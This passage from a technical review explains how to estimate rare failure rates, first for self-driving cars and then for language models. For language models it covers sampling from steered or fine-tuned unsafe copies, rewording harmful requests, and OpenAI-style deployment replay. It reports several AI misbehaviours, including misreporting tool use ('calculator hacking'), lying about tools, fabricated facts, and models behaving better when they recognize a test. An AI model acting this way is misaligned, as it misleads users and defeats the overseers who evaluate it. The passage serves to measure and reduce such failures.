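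The 94.6% measures how good the search program is at causing collisions, not how often the truck would crash. Only the plain simulation can be used to estimate the failure rate, which by the rule of three is at most 1.5 in 1,000 such cut-ins. This bound applies only to an assumed level of sensor error, which Warner and colleagues set at the worst that a safety requirement would allow.

Searches also tend to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method often returned to the same types of failure and to crashes that no driver could have avoided, so they changed the rewards to find a wider range. A developer who fixes every failure from a narrow search may have fixed only one fault. The choice of test cases can also make test scores misleading. *Testing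 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes a public driving leaderboard for adding up failures without explaining how the mix of test cases relates to real-world frequencies.

### When the simulation misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can give a precise estimate that is much too low. Suppose the car in the red-light example also crashes in one in a million ordinary crossings because of a fault that nobody suspects, so its true crash rate is two in a million. The altered simulation includes only about 1,000 ordinary crossings, so it has a 99.9% chance of missing the fault and giving an estimate of about one in a million, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%. The estimates are correct on average only because, in the other 0.1% of cases, the crash has a weight of 2 instead of 0.00002 and the estimate jumps to about one in 1,000.

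The 1,000 ordinary crossings without a crash show only that the crash rate in such crossings is below 3 in 1,000. Importance sampling provides strong evidence about the dangers it makes common, but very little about other dangers. The Michigan method uses a model of a human driver to decide which moves are dangerous, so it provides little evidence about situations where a driverless car fails differently from a person.

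When a simulation method underestimates a failure rate, there is usually no visible symptom. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, showed that general-purpose methods can badly underestimate the failure rate of a complex system while passing the standard diagnostic checks. They proposed estimating an upper bound instead. Their method trains a neural network to draw a boundary that encloses every failure, then measures the probability of everything inside it. The bound is guaranteed under the strong assumption that making a failing situation worse in any respect never makes it safe.

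To check a weighted estimate, researchers can compare it with plain simulation on a milder event that both can measure. O'Kelly and colleagues published eight such comparisons, and the weighted estimate was lower in seven. The two largest gaps were about 2.5 standard errors. In one of them, the weighted estimate was 190 events per million and the plain one was 432. The comparisons share runs, so they are not independent, but missing a kind of failure would produce this pattern.

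Splitting can miss failures too. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) notes that the standard method assumes each level changes shape gradually toward the real failure region. If the first 100 survivors all come close to a rear-end collision, small changes to them may never produce a head-on one. Repeating the procedure from new starting runs can reveal this, because the estimates will disagree if some repetitions find a failure region that others miss.

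### When a few weights dominate

Sometimes the simulation does find the neglected failures, but only a few of them. Suppose 99 failed runs have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 1,000. That one run supplies 91% of the estimate. The effective number of failures is

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

which here is 1.2 instead of 100. Other symptoms are an estimate that jumps upward as runs accumulate and a standard error that grows when it should shrink.

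Developers can limit the weights by drawing some runs from normal conditions. If one run in ten comes from the natural distribution, g(x) is at least a tenth of q(x), so no weight can exceed 10. This prevents the largest jumps in the estimate, but in a set of 2,000 runs, the 200 natural ones will still almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million fault.

### When the simulator is wrong

All these methods estimate the failure rate in the simulated world. If real drivers run red lights five times as often as simulated ones, the car's estimated crash rate is five times too low, and more runs will not correct it. Developers can detect the error by comparing something they can measure both in the simulator and on the road. Once they know the right frequency, they can recalculate the weights without repeating any runs.

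A simulation can reproduce everyday traffic realistically and still get crash rates wrong. At one of the Leeds intersections, the machine-learned drivers crashed at thousands of times the real rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore modeled human error directly, by giving each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle. They then adjusted the error rates until the mix of crashes resembled real records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on Michigan roads. The rates agree partly because the researchers had tuned the simulation to crash data. They had no road data to check its traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

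Matching human crash rates also doesn't check whether the car itself is simulated realistically. In the Autoware tests, the simulator gave the car the exact position of every other vehicle, so the estimated crash rate excludes crashes caused by a failure to detect something. The researchers repeated some tests with a real car on a track, surrounded by virtual traffic, and saw a similar variety of crashes. But they still gave the car the other vehicles' positions, and they did not drive enough laps to compare crash rates.

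A stronger check would compare the simulation's predictions with events common enough to count on the road. If a simulation predicts that a car will brake hard once every 1,000 miles, then 100,000 road miles should contain about 100 such events, and a count below 80 or above 120 would suggest the simulation is wrong. Agreement would support the simulation's accuracy for ordinary hazards, though not necessarily for rare ones.

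Developers could in principle also do this in road tests, by sending cars to dangerous places more often than normal and weighting the results to correct for it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) found no published work that calculated how much driving this would save.

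## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

Testers of a language model don't need a simulator, because they can run the real model as often as their compute budget allows. They first have to choose which probability to estimate. For a single prompt, it is the elicitation probability, which here means the chance that the model gives an answer a grader would count as harmful. For a distribution of prompts, it is the average elicitation probability over that distribution. Most safety tests run each prompt only once or a few times. These tests can find prompts that usually produce harmful answers, but they will nearly always miss a prompt that produces one in every 10,000 runs.

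### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five models trained to refuse such requests, without using any jailbreak. Each model first answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, and then 10,000 times with random sampling, as in normal use.

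| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from 5 requests to about 230. The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B with a few tries per request, but more with 1,000.

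Grading errors could explain part of the increase, because a grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would by itself mark 63% of the requests as harmful. But the result for Olmo-3-7B implies that, if the grader errs equally often on every model, false alarms can account for at most about 18% of the requests on any of them, far below the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Persistent and hostile users

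If every user asks once, the expected number of harmful answers depends on the average elicitation probability over all traffic. For someone who sends the same prompt repeatedly, that prompt's own elicitation probability matters. If it is one in a million, they need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one harmful answer. A hostile user can look for a prompt with a higher probability. If they find one at 1 in 100, they need only 69 attempts, which a script could make in minutes. The assistant's average may still be one in a million, since hardly anyone else sends that prompt. The worst prompt a hostile user can find therefore matters more than the average when a single answer can cause the harm.

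Finding a much worse prompt may take little skill. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording, which would give two attempts a 48% chance of success. The lowest estimates are far too small to confirm with 10,000 plain samples. The highest are more trustworthy because plain sampling from those wordings quickly produced harmful answers.

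With estimates for many prompts, a developer can calculate the chance that a deployment will include a very dangerous one. If a share F of prompts have an elicitation probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds t is

1 − F^n

If one prompt in 1,000 has more than a 10% chance of producing a harmful output, a deployment of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including such a prompt, and a deployment of 10,000 almost certainly will. Angell and colleagues tested this calculation by using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst of the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But the test was easy, because they split the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both groups, and the larger group was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller. Predicting the worst of a billion prompts requires the extrapolation that Anthropic studied.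 Most of Anthropic's tests used the probability of an exact sentence, which could be replaced with an estimate that covers every harmful wording.

### The first estimates, on random inputs

Estimating the probability of very rare harmful answers by direct sampling takes too much computation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began with a simpler version of the problem. Their models always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so all the randomness came from the input. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight specified distributions, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token.

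Wu and Hilton compared two approaches on three small models with one to four layers. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most targets even once.

The first method was importance sampling. It used the model's gradients, which show how each input token affects the target's score, to make tokens that raise that score more common in the sampled inputs. It then weighted the results to correct for this change. The method can only work if it finds inputs that produce the target.

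The second approach, activation extrapolation, can give an estimate without finding an input that produces the target output. Its main version records the model's internal state just before the output on many random inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial states. The estimate is the share of these states that would produce the target output. It is wrong if the two parts tend to take extreme values together.

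Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate of the two. The reference values came from 4.3 billion runs per model and input distribution. A target with a probability of one in a billion would have appeared only about four times in those runs, so its reference value would have an error of about 50%. The study covers single tokens from tiny models on inputs that no user would write, so it tested the estimation methods but did not measure any real danger.

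### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers from larger models. They made an unsafe copy of the model with activation steering, which adds the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples to its activations while it writes. The copy gives harmful answers much more often. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Anyone with both models' parameters can calculate these probabilities exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

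Suppose that 500 of 1,000 answers from the copy are harmful and that these 500 have an average weight of 0.0002. The estimated probability for the original model is 500 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. In 1,000 answers from the original, we would expect only 0.1 harmful ones.

A copy that differs too much from the original model produces very uneven weights. To limit this, the researchers blended the original's token probabilities into the copy's at every step, and they switched to the original after the first few tokens so that later tokens did not affect the weight. They used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the blend and when to switch.

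The method matched estimates from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for two milder faults, flattery and made-up facts. But the main comparison left out every request that produced no harmful answer in the 10,000 plain samples, so it does not show how accurate the method is for rarer outputs. Even for a request that produced one harmful answer in 10,000, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of harm runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the developer has to keep the unsafe copy secure.

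*Iterative Unalignment*, which Yang and colleagues tested on probabilities as low as one in a billion, changes the copy's weights instead of its activations. In each short training cycle, the copy generates a batch of outputs, and the program adjusts a small set of add-on weights to make the target output more likely. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's. The program strengthens this penalty when a few samples start to dominate the estimate and relaxes it when the samples contribute evenly.

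This kind of training needs a signal before the target output has ever appeared, so Yang and colleagues used a score that rises as the output becomes more likely, such as the average log-probability of a target word at each step. For an agent that might gain elevated permissions and delete important data, they suggest scoring how likely it is to issue the delete command. The score can reward harmless cases, since the final count excludes them. It is worse for the score to miss a route to the failure, because the copy may then rarely take that route and the estimate will usually be too low.

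The paper's main test was whether a rare word, rather than a harmful output, would appear in the next 10 to 50 tokens. This made it possible to calculate reliable reference values, because a model assigns a probability to every word at every step, so even outputs that never contain the word help to measure its frequency. For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples of 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small to get within a factor of ten in 95% of repeated estimates, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Including training, the method used about 950 times less computing.

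The method does not save computation on more common outputs. When the target was a sequence of three common words with a probability of about 1 in 400, training brought the method's computation to about 60 times that of plain sampling. For a sequence with a probability of 1 in 800,000, the method needed 1/35 as much computation as plain sampling. It was also less accurate on Gemma-2, a larger model with 2.6 billion parameters, and less efficient when three words could appear in any order. Nobody has yet shown that it works for harmful behavior with many possible wordings, where a suitable score is harder to write and there is no exact reference value.

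### Steering the search without a new model

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. It starts with one complete answer, cuts it at some point and lets the model rewrite the rest. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favoring answers with more extreme scores. Repeating this produces a chain of increasingly unusual answers. The researchers ran chains with ten strengths of bias in each direction, then combined them with ordinary samples to recover the original probabilities.

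They tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model trained to write children's stories, and estimated how often the model would write text that was very hard to read. With about the same number of generated tokens, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than 4.2 million plain samples could. Doubling the chain length changed some estimates in the far tail by almost their full value, so those estimates may be right only to the nearest order of magnitude. The hardest text to read often consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times. A developer could use this finding to write a program that counts repeated tokens as the model generates them and stops the output early.

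The basic method needs no access to weights or token probabilities, but the tester must be able to make the model continue a partly written answer. The method also needs a score with informative values between safe and harmful, because the score can't guide a chain toward harmful answers if almost every answer scores zero. Yang and colleagues ran the method on their rare-word tests with 38% more computing than their own method used. It was accurate for moderately rare words but found no examples of words rarer than about one in 100,000.

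In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also avoid training a new model. They have the original model write many answers in parallel, pausing at regular intervals. At each pause, a program groups similar partial answers, copies some from the small groups and drops some from the large ones. It then adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

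For example, suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, with 90 in an ordinary group and 10 in an unusual one. The program might generate 50 continuations from each group, giving each ordinary one a weight of 0.018 and each unusual one a weight of 0.002. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers. It is correct on average for any grouping, but a bad grouping makes it less precise.

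On a story prompt that led to toxic text about once in 80,000 answers, the best grouping needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. It used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity score later. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling, and random grouping needed over five times as many. Even with the best grouping, estimates from separate runs of 14,336 samples varied by more than the probability itself, so one run would not give a reliable estimate.

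The same experiment included the steering method of Angell and colleagues. The method's estimates varied more than estimates from plain sampling would have with the same budget, so its advantage may depend on the task and on how well the copy suits that task. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble was more accurate than the steering method in the three categories of harm that Liu and colleagues highlight. But two of those categories had failure rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, at which plain sampling would have been about as precise.

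The ensemble has its clearest advantage when testers change their definition of harm after the run. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that over six times as many answers counted as toxic, then reused the old samples. The steering method's estimate was 58% too low, because its copy had concentrated on the original, narrower target. The estimates from the best ensemble versions were off by no more than about 2%.

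### Searching across prompts

All the methods for complete answers described so far estimate the probability for one prompt at a time. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimated a failure rate across a range of prompts. It varied the names and numbers in nine arithmetic word problems to get about 100,000 versions of each. It tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and counted a failure when the majority of several answers was wrong.

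The failures clustered on a few inputs. In one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to concentrate their tests on such values. On another problem, this method required 156 times fewer tests of Gemini than uniform sampling, but most reductions were between 1 and 17 times. The reductions were smaller when fewer answers counted toward the vote. With 8 votes instead of 16, the reduction on the same Gemini problem was about threefold.

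"Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. Most of the measured failure rates were much higher. On one problem they were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. A normal benchmark would not show these differences, because all three models would score 99.9% or more. When a model made no errors in a million tests, Kim and colleagues could report an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million but had no failures to learn from. The method needs access only to a model's prompts and answers, so it can be used on closed models. It also requires a template with known correct answers, and failures that cluster on particular values. Its results describe an equal mix of the template's versions, which may differ from the mix in real use.

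*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, which generates prompts without templates. It draws a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and a fixed formula converts them into tokens using the vocabulary of a separate open model. The resulting text is the prompt. Because the distribution of the numbers is known, the researchers can apply splitting to them, using the severity of the tested model's answers as the score.

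Eshra and colleagues studied answers that are far too long or repeat themselves, which wastes computing power. They tested ten open models and two closed ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could estimate the probability of such answers with as few as 200 prompts. Answer length provides the gradual score that splitting needs and that jailbreaks lack.

The probabilities apply only to the constructed prompts, and the construction method does not ensure that these resemble real requests. Building the prompts with a different open model also changes the result. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common reference for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

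### How to compare estimators

Ordinary measures of error can favor an estimator that misses every failure. Suppose the true probability is one in a million. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared relative error of 1. One that returns ten in a million has a squared relative error of 81, although it is far more useful. Yang and colleagues found this problem in their own results, where the event with the worst underestimates showed the greatest improvement by this measure.

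Wu and Hilton used a different score, based on the Itakura–Saito divergence. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Yang and colleagues measured each estimate's error in orders of magnitude and reported the bound that 95% of repeated estimates stayed within.

| Estimate compared with the truth | Squared relative error | Itakura–Saito loss | Orders of magnitude |
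|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 100 times too low | 0.98 | 94 | 2 |
| 10 times too low | 0.81 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times too high | 81 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 100 times too high | 9,801 | 3.6 | 2 |

The Itakura–Saito loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they expect. Squared error in orders of magnitude does not have this property. If a failure rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100 million, its average is about one in 20,000, and that average determines how many failures to expect. Under squared error in orders of magnitude, a forecaster would do best by reporting one in a million, which is 50 times too low.

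Another weakness of Yang and colleagues' 95% measure is that it excludes the worst 5% of estimates. They accepted this because a few enormous overestimates can dominate an average, and a hundred repetitions of an experiment may include none of them, so an estimator's ranking could depend on luck. For safety decisions, it makes sense to report both how widely the estimates vary and how often they are too low.

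### Calculating the probability from the weights

Every sampling method has trouble estimating the probability of a failure that its search never finds. In principle, researchers could avoid this by calculating the probability from the network's weights. They would work out, layer by layer, how the network changes the distribution of its inputs.

For example, suppose a unit takes 100 independent inputs, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplies each by a weight of 0.1, and adds the results. The total has a variance of 100 × 0.1², or 1, so we can calculate without any sampling that it exceeds 4.75 with a probability of about one in a million.

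Real networks apply a nonlinear function after each such sum, so the values are no longer normally distributed. Units in the same layer also share inputs, which makes their values depend on each other. An exact calculation soon becomes impractical, and small errors in an approximation cause large errors in the tail probability. If the true standard deviation in the example were 5% higher, the probability would be three times as high.

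By May 2026, attempts to estimate rare probabilities this way had been made only on small networks with random weights. Trained language models are much larger, and training creates dependencies between their weights that a random network lacks. Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation is a compromise that samples ordinary internal states and calculates only the last step. They pursued such methods despite the weaker results because a developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure without first finding an example of it.

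### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the tester has the model's weights, and whether the question concerns one prompt or many.

| Question | Access needed | Method | Lowest rates tested | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, fairly common harm | Answers | Plain sampling | About 1 in 10,000 with 10,000 samples | None |
| One prompt, with examples of the harm | Weights | Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
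| One prompt, very rare output with a trainable score | Weights and training | Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing below 1 in 10 million |
| One prompt, with a graded score | Answers, and a way to continue partial ones | Chains of rewritten answers (Dorman and colleagues) | About 1 in 100,000 in an independent check | No single figure |
| One prompt, with a definition of harm that may change | Internal activations for the best version | Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | About 1 in 80,000 | About 2 times fewer samples |
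| Random inputs from a specified distribution | Weights | Importance sampling or extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | 1 in a billion | Thousands of runs where plain sampling needs billions |
| Many versions of one task | Prompts and answers | Learned test distribution (Kim and colleagues) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Usually 1 to 17 times fewer tests |
| Comparison of closed models on a graded behavior | Prompts and answers | RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Depends on the constructed prompts | As few as 200 tests |

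A developer with access to the model's weights could start by sampling each test prompt, and several rewordings of it, a few hundred times. This is enough to find the prompts that fail more than about 1% of the time, and fixing those matters more than estimating their failure rates precisely. The developer can then sample a steered copy of the model on the prompts that produced no harmful answers. At 500 samples each, 1,000 prompts would take 500,000 answers, compared with 10 million at 10,000 samples each. The developer should check some of the higher estimates against plain sampling before trusting the lower ones. Iterative unalignment is worthwhile only for much rarer outputs, and only if a score covers every important way the failure can happen.

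None of this directly covers an agent that works for hours. The experiments on complete answers mostly used short, single replies from small or medium-sized models, and the weights become harder to control as outputs get longer. Outside testers who have only a chat interface can still measure a template or compare models on constructed prompts, but to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one particular request, they may have to rely on plain sampling, which takes about 3 million answers to support a bound of one in a million.

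## Predicting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A failure rate measured on test prompts applies to real use only if the prompts match the operational profile. A company that runs a popular assistant has a good sample of that profile in its logs. OpenAI now replays some of its logged conversations before it releases a new model. The new model writes the next reply in each conversation, and graders count the bad replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this method deployment simulation and compare its forecasts with the rates they measured after release.

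### How the method works

OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It removes identifying details and deletes everything after the chosen message in each conversation. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet on OpenAI's list. For each kind of failure on the updated list, a grader with fixed instructions labels every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the share they flag with the forecast.

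The new model writes only the last reply, so the method can't capture how a whole conversation with it would have gone. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of real use.

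Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 categories of failure for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned. They registered their first forecasts on March 6, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the real rates. The results below use the second set. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

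### How accurate the forecasts were

The method was good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before, got 7 right. Three of that test's six misses were ties, because none of its extremism prompts produced a failure from any of the models. With smaller changes included, the method was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

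OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 7 or 15.

A forecast that takes far less computation did about as well as the simulation for GPT-5.4. It assumes that the new model will fail as often as the previous one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate, and it was in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

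| Failure | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The scoring rule gives the most weight to common failures, and the simulation would have come out ahead if the fabricated-facts category had been excluded. A copying error initially put the previous model's rate for that category at 74. Correcting the error moved the simulation from slightly ahead to slightly behind.

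The simulation did beat the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, this comparison favors the simulation because the previous rate is wrong by at least that factor in all 11. A developer also can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that release. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At a billion replies a day, the forecast would mean 17,000 failures daily and the real rate 352,000. A developer who compared the forecast with the previous model's rate would have expected a sharp fall, but the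 rate tripled. The forecast rests on only three or four flagged replies in a sample of about 200,000 conversations, but chance variation in so small a count could explain only about a threefold error.

### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real service, or because users have started asking for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

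forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate when replaying its own conversations) × (rate when replaying its own conversations ÷ real rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures that of the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies through different software from the live service, which they have since fixed.

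A developer can check the environment before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the failure rates in the replay with the model's known rates. A large gap in one category is a reason to distrust the new model's forecast for that category.

Changes in traffic had a smaller effect but are harder to eliminate. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. The weekly variation suggests using the most recent conversations, rather than conversations from a longer period as the study did.

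### Models that recognize tests

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 replies when it takes a conversation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 99% of the test prompts, the test will show one failure in a million replies, and running more prompts of the same kind will not correct the error. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

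Replayed conversations look much more like real use, because real people wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Alignment evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | Over 99.9% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
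| Its reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

The first row shows what a model can recognize when asked, which may be more than it notices while working. The other two rows depend on the model writing down its suspicions, and in both, replayed traffic scored below real traffic. One possible explanation, from a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that tool errors and other surprises, which also happen in real use, can make a model suspect a test.

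### The lowest rate a replay can measure

OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. This matches the sample size of 200,000 or so conversations from each earlier model, in which a failure at that rate would appear once on average. By the rule of three, a failure would have to be three times as common to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. For its rate to be estimated with a relative error of 10%, it would have to be as common as about one in 2,000.

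An assistant that sends a billion replies a day would fail 5,000 times a day if its failure rate were at OpenAI's limit. Replaying more conversations would lower the limit, but a developer looking for much rarer failures would do better to use importance sampling.

The limit is higher for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. The audit found none. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out at 95% confidence only those more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. The main evidence that the audit would detect a new behavior is that it could have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

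### When the grader is wrong

All these failure rates measure how often a grader flags replies, and the grader's mistakes matter more as real failures become rarer. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is bad, and the grader catches every bad reply but also wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. In a million replies, it flags the 10 bad ones and about 100 good ones. About ten of every eleven flags are then false, and the measured failure rate is 11 times the true one.

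A developer who knows how often the grader errs can correct for this. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of bad replies that the grader catches, and f the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. The expected share of flagged replies, m, is

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (m − f)/(s − f)

In the example, m is 11 per 100,000, f is 10 per 100,000 and s is 1, so the corrected rate is 1 per 100,000. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

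The correction is unstable at low failure rates because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the grader actually flags 11 good replies per 100,000 and the developer believes it flags 10, the corrected rate is twice the true rate. If it actually flags 8, the corrected rate is negative. The table shows how the same 10% mistake about f affects the estimate at different failure rates.

| True failure rate | Bad replies flagged per million | Good replies flagged per million | Share of flags that are false | Corrected rate if f is 10% higher than believed |
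|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 1% too high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 10% too high |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% | 2 times the true rate |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 100 | 99% | 11 times the true rate |

To measure f to within 10%, the developer needs about 100 false flags, which takes about a million replies that people have confirmed to be good. Even if the developer knows f exactly, the number of flags in a million replies typically varies by about 10 from sample to sample, and only about 10 of those replies are bad. The developer would then need about 110 million replies to estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 10%, compared with 10 million for a perfect grader.

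Having people read the flagged replies is usually cheaper. In the example, they would read 110 replies to find the 10 real failures in a million. They would not see the failures that the grader missed. A developer can estimate s by testing the grader on replies already known to be bad, but those may be easier to recognize than the ones it misses.

Comparing the forecast with real traffic does not reveal grader errors either, because the same graders label both sets of replies. If most flags were false, the two rates could agree closely regardless of how often the model failed. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Some of the published rates are low enough to show that false flags were rare. The extremism grader flagged only about 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies, so its false flags on that traffic cannot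 have been much more common than that. The rate for fabricated facts, 322 per 100,000, is too high to rule out many false flags.

### Replaying the work of agents

Replay is harder for an agent, whose next step depends on what its tools return. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

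The test used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A judge model compared each simulated continuation with the real one and had to identify which was real. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, about the rate expected from guessing.

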